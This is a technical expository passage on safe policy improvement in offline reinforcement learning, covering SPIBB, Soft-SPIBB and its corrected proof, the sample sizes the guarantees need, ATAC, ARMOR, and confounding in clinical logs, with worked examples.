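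Petrik and colleagues prove that this optimization is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast general method for it, which nobody has found, would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

The problem is hard even when the new policy is fixed and one only wants to find the plausible environment in which it compares worst with the baseline. Finding an environment that makes a single policy do badly would be easy, because one could work out the most damaging outcome for each state in turn. But this environment has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline at the same time. Where both policies pass through a state, an outcome that hurts one may also hurt the other, and whether it is worth choosing depends on what happens in all the other states.

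The proof shows that such problems can encode SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true, for example "(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b)". Petrik and colleagues represent each variable by a state with two plausible outcomes, one for true and one for false, and add two more states for each place where a variable appears in the formula. They set the transitions and rewards so that only outcomes corresponding to a solution can give the new policy −1 and the baseline +1. A fast method for finding the worst environment would therefore also solve SAT quickly, and no fast method for SAT is known.

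The problem is easy in the special case where the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same performance in every plausible environment, so only the new policy's worst case matters. Petrik and colleagues base a practical algorithm on the assumption that these effects are known, since the baseline produced the data and its actions should be well recorded. They tested it on a simulated website with 36 customer states and on buying and selling energy with a battery. On the website, it reliably improved on the baseline and did much better than the other methods when samples were few, while the policy that was best for the estimated model could be far worse than the baseline. In the battery problem, it did best in most cases, though these results are averages over only five runs.

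However, this assumption is strong. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, as the clinicians do, then assuming the effects of its actions are known means assuming all effects are known, and the algorithm becomes Basic RL. They add that the approximation has no safety proof and that the separate test needed to restore the guarantee consistently failed in their experiments.

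### The SPIBB rule

Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB, replaces the hard optimization with a rule about counts. The user sets a threshold, N∧. Any pair of a state and an action that the log records fewer than N∧ times goes into a set of rare pairs, and for those pairs the new policy has to copy the baseline's probability exactly. The rest of the probability in each state is free, and all of it goes to the best of the well-recorded actions. (The "bootstrapping" in the method's name means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the bootstrap used for confidence bounds.)

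Consider one state with four actions and a threshold of 10. The value of an action is the estimated return from taking it and then following the current policy.

| Action | Baseline probability | Times recorded | Estimated value | SPIBB, proven version | SPIBB, relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
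| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Actions 3 and 4 are rare in the data, so they keep their baseline probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining probability of 0.7 goes to action 2, which has a higher estimated value than action 1. This raises the state's estimated value from 1.27 to 1.47. Basic RL would always take action 3, whose estimated value of 2.0 is based on four observations.

The proven version also has to keep taking action 4, even though that action looks terrible. Laroche and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version, which the safety proof doesn't cover. It may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. Here it drops action 4 and moves its 0.1 probability to action 2, for an estimated value of 1.6.

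Changing the policy in one state affects the values of actions that lead there, so SPIBB repeats the calculation. It starts from the baseline, estimates the value of every action under the current policy, shifts the free probability in each state to the best well-recorded action, and estimates the values again. This is *policy iteration* with the added constraint that the policy must copy the baseline on rare pairs. It converges to the best such policy for the estimated model, and the constraint adds little computing time.

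In the clinic, both drugs pass a threshold of 10, so SPIBB returns "always B" from the same 1,000 patients that were too few for the t-test. With a threshold of 250, B counts as rare and keeps its share of 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 can only go to A, so SPIBB returns the baseline. Because it can fall back on the baseline this way, SPIBB doesn't need a No Solution Found output. But its result depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 10, an action recorded nine times must keep its baseline probability, while the probability of one recorded ten times can change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) makes this cutoff gradual. SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates from the log.

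### The theorem and its proof

Let V be the largest possible size of the return, and let ε be the error bound for an action recorded exactly N∧ times:

ε = √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

This is the earlier formula with an extra factor of 2, since the rewards are now estimates as well. For the proven version, Laroche and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true gain over the baseline ≥ estimated gain − 4εV / (1 − γ)

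The slack ζ is therefore 4εV/(1 − γ) minus the estimated gain.

Rare actions make this difficult to prove, because the new policy still takes them and the log has too little data to show what they do. The proof therefore treats a well-recorded action, plus any rare actions that follow it before the next free choice, as one long action. The baseline and every policy that SPIBB can return are then ways of choosing among these long actions. Since the baseline produced the log, the rare actions appear in it about as often as they will under the new policy, so their effects don't have to be estimated separately. The proof only has to estimate the effects of the long actions, each of which begins with a state-action pair that passed the threshold.

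If the model's error for each long action is at most ε, then its estimate of any allowed policy's performance is off by at most 2εV/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors accumulate over the steps that still matter after discounting, about 20 when γ is 0.95. The new policy may be worse than its estimate by this amount, and the baseline better by the same amount, so the estimated gain can overstate the true gain by up to 4εV/(1 − γ). The estimated gain is never negative, because the baseline was one of the policies SPIBB could have chosen.

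If V stays the same, the slack grows only in proportion to the number of steps that matter, so long episodes are less of a problem for SPIBB than for importance sampling. But SPIBB needs a model, and its proof requires a finite number of states.

### The threshold in the proof and the threshold in use

To see how much data this requires, take a small problem with 25 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. Let the slack be 0.1 and δ be 0.05. Laroche and colleagues begin with a result for Basic RL, which is safe if the log records every pair at least this many times:

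N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

The fraction is 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so each pair needs about 8.2 million observations. A five-by-five board has 100 pairs, so it needs about 820 million observations in all.

SPIBB doesn't need this much data everywhere, which is why Galesloot and colleagues call it a practical alternative. But any state-action pair on which it departs from the baseline still has to pass the threshold. If one doesn't count on an estimated gain, the SPIBB theorem sets that threshold four times as high, at 33 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of two in their proof is unnecessary, and removing it would bring the threshold back to 8.2 million.

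In their experiments, the thresholds are mostly between 5 and 20. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tuned SPIBB for performance on two test problems and chose thresholds of 7 and 10.

With a threshold of 10, the slack in the 25-state problem is about 181. Returns there can't exceed 1, so no policy could violate the guarantee. The error bound ε is 2.26, but two sets of probabilities are at most 2 apart, so the plausible set excludes nothing for an action recorded ten times. The slack drops to 1 only at about 328,000 observations per state-action pair.

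Raising δ from 0.05 to 1, which is no confidence at all, only lowers the requirement from 8.2 million to 7.2 million. The change is small because most of the logarithm comes from the 2^|S| term, which allows for the possibility that every state leads to every other. The small slack and the long horizon together multiply the requirement by 40,000, because the proof assumes that the errors at every step could all point in the worst direction.

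Others have also found that the guarantees require impractical amounts of data. Scholl and colleagues set out to test them on a 25-state problem about a boat near a waterfall. The baseline's performance was about 30 and the best possible was 43. Even with an allowed loss of 8, SPIBB would have needed roughly two million visits to each state-action pair, so they left it out of the test because it would have just returned the baseline. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, prove a tighter bound, but it still requires over 10 million samples per pair with 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice. Engelen and colleagues cite the practice of setting the threshold by hand as evidence that the methods scale badly.

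The theorem shows that, with a high enough threshold, rare state-action pairs can't invalidate the safety guarantee, and the policy still improves wherever there is enough data. It doesn't show that a threshold of 10 is high enough, so any evidence that SPIBB is safe at that threshold has to come from experiments.

### 100,000 simulated logs

On small problems, Laroche and colleagues generated a random log, trained a policy on it with each method and calculated the policy's true performance. They did this 100,000 times, enough to see failures that a handful of runs would miss. They report both the average over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%.

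The first problem was a five-by-five grid with a goal in the far corner. Each move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline had a performance of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a performance of 0.6. The logs contained between 10 and 10,000 episodes.

Basic RL improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log may contain them only once or twice. Like drug C, these actions can look good by luck. Collecting more data with the same baseline fixes this problem only slowly.

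Both versions of SPIBB avoided these disasters. The worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline for nearly all thresholds and log sizes, except that the proven version fell slightly below it with low thresholds and only ten episodes. The relaxed version has no proof but did better on both measures, probably because a reasonable baseline takes bad actions less often than good ones, so rare actions tend to be bad and dropping them usually helps. When Laroche and colleagues collected the logs with random moves instead, the proven version did slightly better, but neither version was fully safe with thresholds up to 10 and logs of 20 episodes or fewer.

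Two other model-based methods show how caution can go wrong. One chose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the plausible set, without comparing it to the baseline. It stayed in the middle of the board, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. The other, reward-adjusted MDP, subtracts from each action's reward a penalty that shrinks as the action's count grows. It matched the relaxed SPIBB on average with a penalty setting of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. Even at the best setting, some runs with small logs did very badly.

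Laroche and colleagues randomly generated the second set of problems, with 4 actions and 50 states (25 according to the paper's appendix), and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, Basic RL and the penalty method did best and were also safe, while SPIBB was too cautious with small logs. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way from random to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Keeping the baseline is most useful when the baseline is good.

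Calling that last case "safe" is a little generous. Laroche and colleagues count a score of −0.5 as good, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the optimum is 1. They have a point, because the baseline was already so close to the optimum that −0.5 is a loss of only about 5% of the distance between random and optimal play. They also say that the theorem predicts such a loss, but with a threshold of 10 the theorem would allow any loss.

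A clinic also couldn't choose its threshold the way Laroche and colleagues did. They used a simulator to see how each value performed over thousands of logs, whereas a clinic has one log and no way to look up the true performance of the resulting policy. The results suggest that SPIBB is fairly insensitive to the exact threshold, since 20 was also safe on the board and still came close to the optimum with large logs. The user has to guess whether the same thresholds suit a problem with different dynamics.

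### The comparison with importance sampling

Laroche and colleagues also ran Thomas and colleagues' high-confidence policy improvement. On the board it was nearly safe, but it fell well short of the optimum, and SPIBB beat it. These results depend on δ, which Laroche and colleagues set to 0.9 after trying values from 0.1 to 1, because 0.9 gave the best compromise between average and worst-case results.

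A δ of 0.9 allows a bad policy to be accepted up to nine times out of ten, so it offers little protection. It also places the t-test's "lower" bound about 1.28 standard errors *above* the estimate, so a policy can pass even if its estimated performance is below the floor. This version also used the test data to choose among as many as eleven mixtures of the old and new policies, whereas Thomas and colleagues allow only one candidate.

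This was not unfair to importance sampling, since a stricter δ would have led to fewer improvements, but it means that the experiment compared two methods without their guarantees. It shows that SPIBB is the better rule of thumb on small problems with short logs, but not which method would give more improvement at a confidence of 95% that actually holds. At that confidence, SPIBB would give no improvement on these logs, because no state-action pair would come anywhere near the threshold. The t-test can at least certify a change with a few thousand short episodes, as it did in the clinic.

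### Counting when no state repeats

Counts are not useful when states are continuous. A helicopter, for example, is never in exactly the same position at the same speed twice, so every count would be 0 or 1. For such problems, Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. To train the network, DQN computes a target for each recorded step from the reward and the value of the best next action. SPIBB-DQN changes the target so that rare next actions keep their baseline probabilities and the remaining probability goes to the best of the other actions.

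It uses *pseudo-counts* instead of counts. Each record of the same action adds 1 if its state is identical, less if its state is a short distance away, and nothing beyond a distance of 1. Five fairly similar records might add up to a count of three.

Laroche and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter that had to reach a target corner by choosing among nine combinations of thrust. The baseline was a partly trained network with some randomness added. They ran each setting 300 times, on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, and reported results for the worst 10% of runs instead of the worst 1%.

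Ordinary DQN performed much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. Even on a single log, the results depended heavily on the random numbers used in training. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and its worst 10% of runs also did so at thresholds of 8 or more. These improvements remained when the helicopter's movements were noisier. With less noise, the baseline did better and was harder to improve on.

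Laroche and colleagues prove that the modified targets lead to the same policy as ordinary SPIBB, but only with finitely many states and true counts, so the theorem doesn't cover pseudo-counts. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) still describes existing guarantees as largely limited to offline problems whose states can all be listed in a table. A pseudo-count is also only as good as its measure of distance. For a helicopter, nearby positions and speeds lead to similar results. But a distance measure could treat two patients as similar because their charts differ in a single entry, even if that entry is an allergy to the drug.

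## Tighter bounds, softer limits and neural networks

Soft-SPIBB, the method from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, gives each state a budget for change instead of a threshold. In state s, the new policy π may depart from the baseline π_b on any action, as long as

Σₐ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) is an error bound inversely proportional to the square root of the action's count, and ε is the budget, which the user sets. Changing an action's probability by a given amount uses more of the budget when the action has been recorded less often.

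In the earlier state with four actions, the log records the actions 50, 30, 4 and 2 times. If e is 1/√N for simplicity, moving ten percentage points of probability from action 1 to action 2 uses 0.1 × (0.14 + 0.18), or 0.032, of the budget, and moving them to action 3 instead uses 0.064. With a budget of 0.1, the new policy could move about 31 points to action 2 or about 16 points to action 3, which has the highest estimated value but only four observations. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would move all 40 points to action 2 and none to action 3.

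### The flaw in the safety proof

The Soft-SPIBB paper claimed that its algorithms were provably safe, and later papers repeated the claim. Scholl and colleagues showed that the claim was wrong.

The claim assumed that, during an episode, the error bound for the next state and action is on average at most κ times the current one, where κ is less than 1/γ. Scholl and colleagues give a simple environment that violates this assumption. One state has a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the first state, each end state gets only about N/n of them, so its error bound is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the bound may grow by a factor of at most 1.05, but two end states give a factor of 1.41. The same can happen when a treatment leads to several states that patients rarely reach in any other way. Scholl and colleagues also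 checked randomly generated problems and found none with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held throughout.

Another theorem in the original paper doesn't need this assumption, but it requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state. Soft-SPIBB doesn't ensure this if it updates the policy more than once. The proof also applied a concentration inequality for averages of independent observations to values computed from a model, and Scholl and colleagues saw no justification for that step.

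Their corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, estimates the value of an action by averaging the returns that actually followed it in the log. It then adds the missing constraint: by these estimates, the new policy must be at least as good as the baseline in every state. If the returns recorded for each state-action pair are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy loses at most

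εG / (1 − γ)

in any state, where G is the largest possible size of a return.

The proof starts from the identity that the gain from a new policy is a sum over the steps it takes. Each step contributes the change in each action's probability multiplied by the baseline's true value for that action, summed over the actions. The budget limits the error from replacing the true values with the recorded averages to εG per step. After the replacement, each step contributes the estimated gain in its state, which the added constraint keeps from being negative.

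This argument uses only the value of each action, not the probability of every next state, so the 2^|S| term disappears from the error bound. In the earlier problem with 25 states, 4 actions and a slack of 0.1, the budget ε has to be 0.005. Moving all the probability from one action to another then takes about 2.7 million observations of each action, compared with SPIBB's threshold of 33 million. Moving one percentage point takes only about 265, but much of that guarantee comes from the small size of the change. If returns lie between 0 and 1, moving one point in every state could lower the return by at most 0.2 even with no data.

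### Soft limits in experiments

Scholl and colleagues compared nine methods on random 50-state problems and on the problem with the boat near a waterfall, with 10,000 runs of each. Methods that subtract a penalty from the value of uncertain actions had the best average performance. Methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. The best restricting method was a variant of Soft-SPIBB that does not count decreases in an action's probability toward its limit on policy changes, but this variant has no safety proof. The corrected algorithm did slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB, and both versions of SPIBB did worst in this group.

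These results provide little evidence about the guarantees, because Scholl and colleagues tuned each method for performance. All the Soft-SPIBB variants used δ = 1, which means a confidence level of zero.

In a separate experiment on the boat problem, they chose settings that gave meaningful bounds. The baseline's performance was 29.5, and the corrected algorithm's guaranteed minimum was 21.5. They also tested DUIPI, which estimates the variance of each action's value and penalizes actions with high variance. The table gives the average performance over the worst 1% of runs.

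| Steps in the log | Corrected Soft-SPIBB | Same, with a variance-based error bound | DUIPI | DUIPI's own lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds held in every run. But the corrected algorithm guaranteed only that performance would not fall by more than eight points, and it needed a million steps to gain about three points. An error bound that accounts for the variance of the returns doubled that gain with the same guarantee.

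Only DUIPI certified an improvement, with about 4,000 steps per state-action pair on average. Its bound assumes that the value estimates are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them, so it is closer to the t-test in Thomas and colleagues' "semi-safe" algorithm than to a full proof.

### Fewer observations for the same guarantee

Wienhöft and colleagues kept SPIBB as it was and tightened the proof. They treat each outcome as the answer to a series of yes-or-no questions. If a patient may recover, stay ill or have a bleed, one asks whether the patient recovered and, if not, whether there was a bleed. Each answer has a single unknown probability, like a biased coin, and multiplying the probabilities along the way gives back the original ones. The questions appear only in the proof, so the user runs ordinary SPIBB and needs

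N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

observations per state-action pair. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas the old one grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

In the 25-state problem, the threshold falls from 33 million to 18 million. The saving is greater for larger problems: with 100 states and δ = 0.1, the formulas of Wienhöft and colleagues give 21 million instead of 100 million. That is about a fivefold saving, and the formulas give a tenfold saving at about 250 states, although Wienhöft and colleagues describe it as tenfold at around 100. A more exact interval for each probability, based on the beta distribution, lowers the 21 million to about 16 million.

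They also tried the new bound at realistic sample sizes. They computed the slack of a hand-set threshold, then found the lower threshold that gives the same slack under the new proof. With this lower threshold, SPIBB needed about half as much data to start improving on the baseline on the five-by-five board. The reduction is real, but the slack they matched was loose, as it is with any hand-set threshold.

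Engelen and colleagues get a larger reduction by asking the user for more knowledge. On a frozen lake, for example, the probability of slipping may be the same on every square. The user doesn't have to know this probability, only that the squares share it. The algorithm can then pool observations across the squares, so an action logged five times on each of 40 squares has a count of 200. If all 100 state-action pairs in the 25-state problem shared their probabilities, 18 million observations in total would be enough, or 180,000 per pair.

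Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome under another choice, no optimal policy would use it. This requires knowing which states can follow which, but not how often they do.

In experiments with 1,024 random seeds per problem, pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the five-by-five board and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions cut it by up to about the same factor in simulated taxi and Pac-Man problems.

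However, pooling makes the effects of unlucky data worse, because a wrong estimate affects every state that shares it. In three of the five problems, some runs ended below the baseline, and they fell further below it with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within the allowed limit and that a higher threshold reduced them. But the limit was about 2,895 in the taxi problem, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

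The user's knowledge also has to be correct. If a clinic pools smokers and nonsmokers but a drug works differently in the two groups, the pooled recovery rate will be wrong for both, and more data won't fix it.

These improvements haven't made the guarantee practical. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still described the number of observations it requires as prohibitively large.

### Training against the worst critic

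When there are too many states to list, Soft-SPIBB can use the same distance-based pseudo-counts as SPIBB-DQN. In the helicopter problem, with 300 training runs per setting, the soft version had a higher average return than SPIBB-DQN and did better in its worst 10% of runs. With its best setting, even those worst runs beat the baseline's average. Neither version has a safety guarantee once a neural network estimates the values.

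Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without counts altogether. Their method, ATAC, trains a policy together with a *critic*, a function f that estimates the value of each action in each state. It scores a policy π by its estimated advantage over the recorded actions:

L(π, f) = average over the log of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

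Here f(s, a) is the value of the recorded action, and f(s, π) is the average value of the actions π would take in the same state. For each policy, ATAC uses the critic that minimizes L plus β times a penalty for contradicting the recorded rewards and transitions. It then looks for the policy with the highest L. Cheng and colleagues call this *relative pessimism* because the critic gives a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's improvement over the baseline, rather than of the new policy's value alone.

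If β is 0, the critic can contradict the clinic's log without penalty, so it can give a value of 0 to whichever drug the new policy uses more than the clinicians did and a value of 1 to the other. Every departure from the baseline then gets a negative score, and the best policy is to copy the clinicians. If we treat the recorded recovery rates as exact, the best policy gives B to 36% of patients at β = 10 and to all of them at β = 50. "Always C" still scores about −0.8 at β = 50, because a critic that values drug C at 0 contradicts only three records and incurs a penalty of 0.15.

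Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is no worse than the behavior policy for any β ≥ 0. A critic that used the new policy's true values would incur no penalty, because those values are consistent with the data. The worst critic's score therefore can't be higher than the true gain, apart from a factor of 1 − γ. As in Petrik and colleagues' proof, the baseline scores zero against itself, so the best policy must score at least zero and its true gain can't be negative.

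### Training against the worst model

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to models of the environment. Its method, ARMOR, considers all models that fit the log almost as well as the best-fitting one, and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy across those models. Petrik and colleagues proved that this worst-case improvement is hard to optimize. ARMOR optimizes it approximately, using neural networks.

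The reference policy can differ from the one that produced the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The log contains only moves to the left, which lead to a reward of 0.1, while the reference policy always moves right and receives a reward of 1.0. A typical offline method would learn to go left. But the log is also consistent with models in which going right leads to a high reward, and in those models the reference would outperform any policy that goes left. Their method, ARMOR, therefore copies the reference where it has no data. A hospital could use this to compare a new policy with its official guideline even if its doctors had often departed from the guideline.

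### What "never worse" assumes

The proof for ATAC requires that

- the critic can represent the true values of every policy under consideration;
- the policy network can represent the behavior policy;
- the log is large enough for its averages to be exact;
- training finds the exact solution.

For finite logs, Cheng and colleagues add a condition on what the critic can represent and assume that the policy's training does as well in the long run as any fixed policy.

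ARMOR's theorem covers finite logs and guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the reference, with no slack. The guarantee requires the true environment to be among the models the network can represent and the reference to be among the available policies. The user must also be able to look up what the reference would do in any state.

The set of models must also be large enough for the guarantee to hold. ARMOR includes every model whose total fitting error is within α of the best, and the theorem requires α to be at least a constant times ln(|M|/δ), where |M| is the number of possible models. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, so the logarithm is about 22 million. If the constant were 1 and the dataset had a million steps, a model could fit the data worse than the best model by an average of 22 units of log-probability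 per step and still be in the set. Such a set excludes very little, so the safest policy would mostly copy the reference. In practice, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty whose weight the user chooses, and training solves the problem only approximately.

A test on held-out data assumes independent episodes, known action probabilities and a stable environment, but nothing about how the policy was found. It can reject a policy when training has gone wrong. ATAC and ARMOR have no such test. They return a policy even if the critic can't represent the true values or training stops at a poor solution, and the user can't tell from the log that the theorem no longer applies.

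The experimental evidence for these methods is encouraging but limited. On simulated robot tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets, ATAC generally outperformed earlier methods, and on one task it beat the behavior policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10. That robustness matters to a user who can't test different settings. But Cheng and colleagues used only ten random seeds for these comparisons, too few to reliably detect a failure that occurs in one run out of a hundred.

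### Methods that only stay close to the data

Many offline methods make a simpler compromise. TD3+BC trains a policy to choose actions to which the critic assigns a high value, and penalizes their squared distance from the recorded actions. IQL learns values from the recorded actions alone, then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones that did better than expected. In both, the user sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the data.

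*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* gives a bound for policies that such methods train in one or more steps:

improvement ≥ (a term that grows with the distance moved) − (optimization errors) − 2 × (critic error)

The critic error is the critic's largest error in assessing any policy along the way. Nobody can compute it from the log, and the paper does not assume it is small. The bound explains why a good critic makes improvement likely, but a user can't calculate a minimum performance from it.

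The same paper measured how performance changes as the anchor weakens, using nine D4RL tasks with four seeds each. With strong anchoring, TD3+BC had an average score of 66.6, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The average fell to 41.9 with moderate anchoring and to 19.3 with weak anchoring, where two thirds of the combinations of task and setting scored below 20. Splitting the policy change into four smaller steps, each anchored to the policy before it, raised the averages to 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4, respectively. Performance still collapsed in more than a third of the cases with weak anchoring. As with SPIBB's threshold, the researchers needed a simulator to see which settings worked.

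Delgrange and colleagues prove improvement results for neural networks, but in a setting where each new policy must be tried out to collect fresh data before the next update. Their method, DeepSPI, is based on keeping each action's new probability between 2 − C and C times the old one, with C between 1 and 2. If C is 1.2, one update could change the clinicians' 20% probability of choosing drug B to anything from 16% to 24%. In problems with finitely many states and exact estimates of each action's advantage, repeated updates of this kind never lower performance and eventually reach the optimum. Another theorem allows for errors in a learned model of the environment.

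With a fixed log and a finite set of states, SPIBB and the corrected Soft-SPIBB give a guarantee that the user can compute from the data, although it is usually too loose to be useful. ATAC, ARMOR, TD3+BC and IQL give no computable guarantee for a trained network, but the user can still test the resulting policies on held-out data.

TD3+BC learns a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, such as a thrust of 0.4137. A log of continuous actions will almost never contain that exact number, so nearly every importance weight is zero and the policy fails such a test however good it is. Adding some randomness to the policy makes the weights positive, but over a long episode their product can still vary too much for the policy to pass.

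## When the baseline is a person: unknown rules, hidden information and missing rewards

Both the test on held-out episodes and SPIBB require the baseline's action probabilities, which few clinicians could state. Clinicians also notice things that nobody records, and some treat all similar patients the same way. Often, nobody has scored the results.

### Estimating a person's habits

The simplest way to estimate a person's action probabilities is to calculate, for each state in the log, the share of times they took each action. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* uses these shares in place of the true probabilities in SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB.

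For a single decision, estimating the probability from the log can even help. In the earlier log where 220 patients happened to get B instead of 200, importance sampling with the true probability of 0.2 estimated the value of "always B" as 0.935. With the estimated probability of 0.22, the estimate is 187 / 0.22 / 1,000 = 0.85, which is B's recorded recovery rate.

Sequences of decisions are harder. The paper proves that a method with risk δ and slack ζ still gives a guarantee over the true baseline when it works from the estimate, but both numbers go up:

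new risk = δ + 2δ′

new slack = ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of episodes, R_max is the largest reward for one step, and δ′ is a further risk that the user chooses. The slack grows because the copy may perform worse than the person, and only more episodes can reduce this added slack. Otherwise, as the paper points out, one could take an empty log, claim that an expert produced it, and get a guarantee of matching the expert.

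In the earlier problem with 25 states and 4 actions, the extra slack takes about 25 million episodes to fall to 0.1 when rewards are at most 1 and δ′ = 0.01. Part of the proof is also informal, because it applies SPIBB's guarantee to the estimated baseline on the grounds that this policy could have produced the log, but SPIBB's theorem assumes a baseline that doesn't depend on the data.

The method seems to do better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. On the helicopter problem, the researchers generated 1,000 logs for each setting and counted how often the new policy beat the true baseline.

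| | Log of 3,000 steps | Log of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network copy of the baseline, unimproved | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| SPIBB with true probabilities | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with the copy | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB with true probabilities | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB with the copy | 76.0% | 99.6% |

With the smaller log, the copy had an average return of 1.47, compared with 2.27 for the original, so SPIBB had to make up that loss before it could improve on the original. With 10,000 steps, not knowing the baseline did little harm. But this baseline was a fixed program that used only information in the log, and a person is probably harder to copy.

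Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show the cost of imitation more directly. They train a network to predict the recorded actions, then use its internal summary of each state as the input to an offline learning method. For methods that limit changes to the baseline, they prove that

new performance ≥ baseline's performance + estimated gain − ε_Δ − ε_β

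where ε_Δ is the possible error in the estimated gain and ε_β is how much worse the imitation performs than the person. If the estimated gain is three points, its error one point and the imitation error four, the new policy may be two points worse than the person and still satisfy the bound.

The bound on ε_β includes the average difference between the imitation's action probabilities and the person's. A user can't compute this because the log records only which action the person took each time. Even a perfect imitation of someone who prescribes B one time in five will often fail to predict the next prescription.

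### Many people in one log

Zang and colleagues define the *effective behavior policy* of a data set as the proportion of times each action was taken in each state, regardless of who took it. For a log from a whole clinic, this policy is an average over clinicians and may match none of them. Suppose one clinician gives B to 35% of patients and another gives it to 5%, and patients are assigned to them at random. At the recovery rates in the original log, 78.5% of the first clinician's patients recover and 75.5% of the second's. A new policy with a recovery rate of 78% would improve on the 77% average but lower the recovery rate for the first clinician's patients.

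Averaging can do more damage when patients return to the same clinician. Suppose every patient has two visits, and one clinician in five always gives B while the others always give A. B appears at 20% of visits in the log, so a patient who got B twice has an estimated weight of 1/(0.2 × 0.2), or 25. But one patient in five got B twice, so the correct weight is 5. If 17% of these patients recovered, the estimate for "always B" is 0.2 × 0.17 × 25, or 85%, instead of 17%. Adding the previous drug to the state corrects this, because a patient who got B at the first visit was certain to get it again.

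Habits also change over time. Suppose the clinic's 1,000 patients came in equal numbers over two years. In the first year, the clinicians gave B to 10% of patients, and 70% of patients recovered on either drug. In the second year, they gave B to 30%, and better nursing raised recovery to 84% on either drug. In the combined log, 80.5% of patients on B recovered, compared with 76.1% on A, although the drugs work equally well. B looks better because most of its patients came in the second year. Estimating the probabilities separately for each year removes the difference.

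The user still has to choose which baseline the guarantee refers to. The clinic's recovery rate averages 77% over both years but is currently 84%, so a policy could match the recorded average and still lower recovery by seven points. The proof for estimated baselines avoids these problems by assuming that every episode comes independently from one fixed policy.

### What the clinician saw and the log left out

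A clinician who can see how ill a patient is may save a strong drug for the worst cases. If the log doesn't record severity, the drug's results will look bad because its patients were sicker to begin with. This is *unobserved confounding*, in which something missing from the data influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

In the following version of the clinic, B is better than A for every kind of patient, and the clinicians give B mostly to severe cases.

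| | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 mild cases | 684 of 760 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| 200 severe cases | 12 of 40 (30%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| What the log shows | 696 of 800 (87%) | 118 of 200 (59%) |

In the log, B looks 28 points worse than A. An algorithm given only the bottom row will propose "always A", with an estimated recovery rate of 87%. The t-test's lower bound for this policy is 84%, above the clinicians' own rate of 81.4%, so the policy passes. But its true recovery rate is 78%, which is lower than the clinicians' rate and the 86% that "always B" would achieve. More patients wouldn't help, because a larger log would only bring the lower bound closer to the wrong estimate of 87%.

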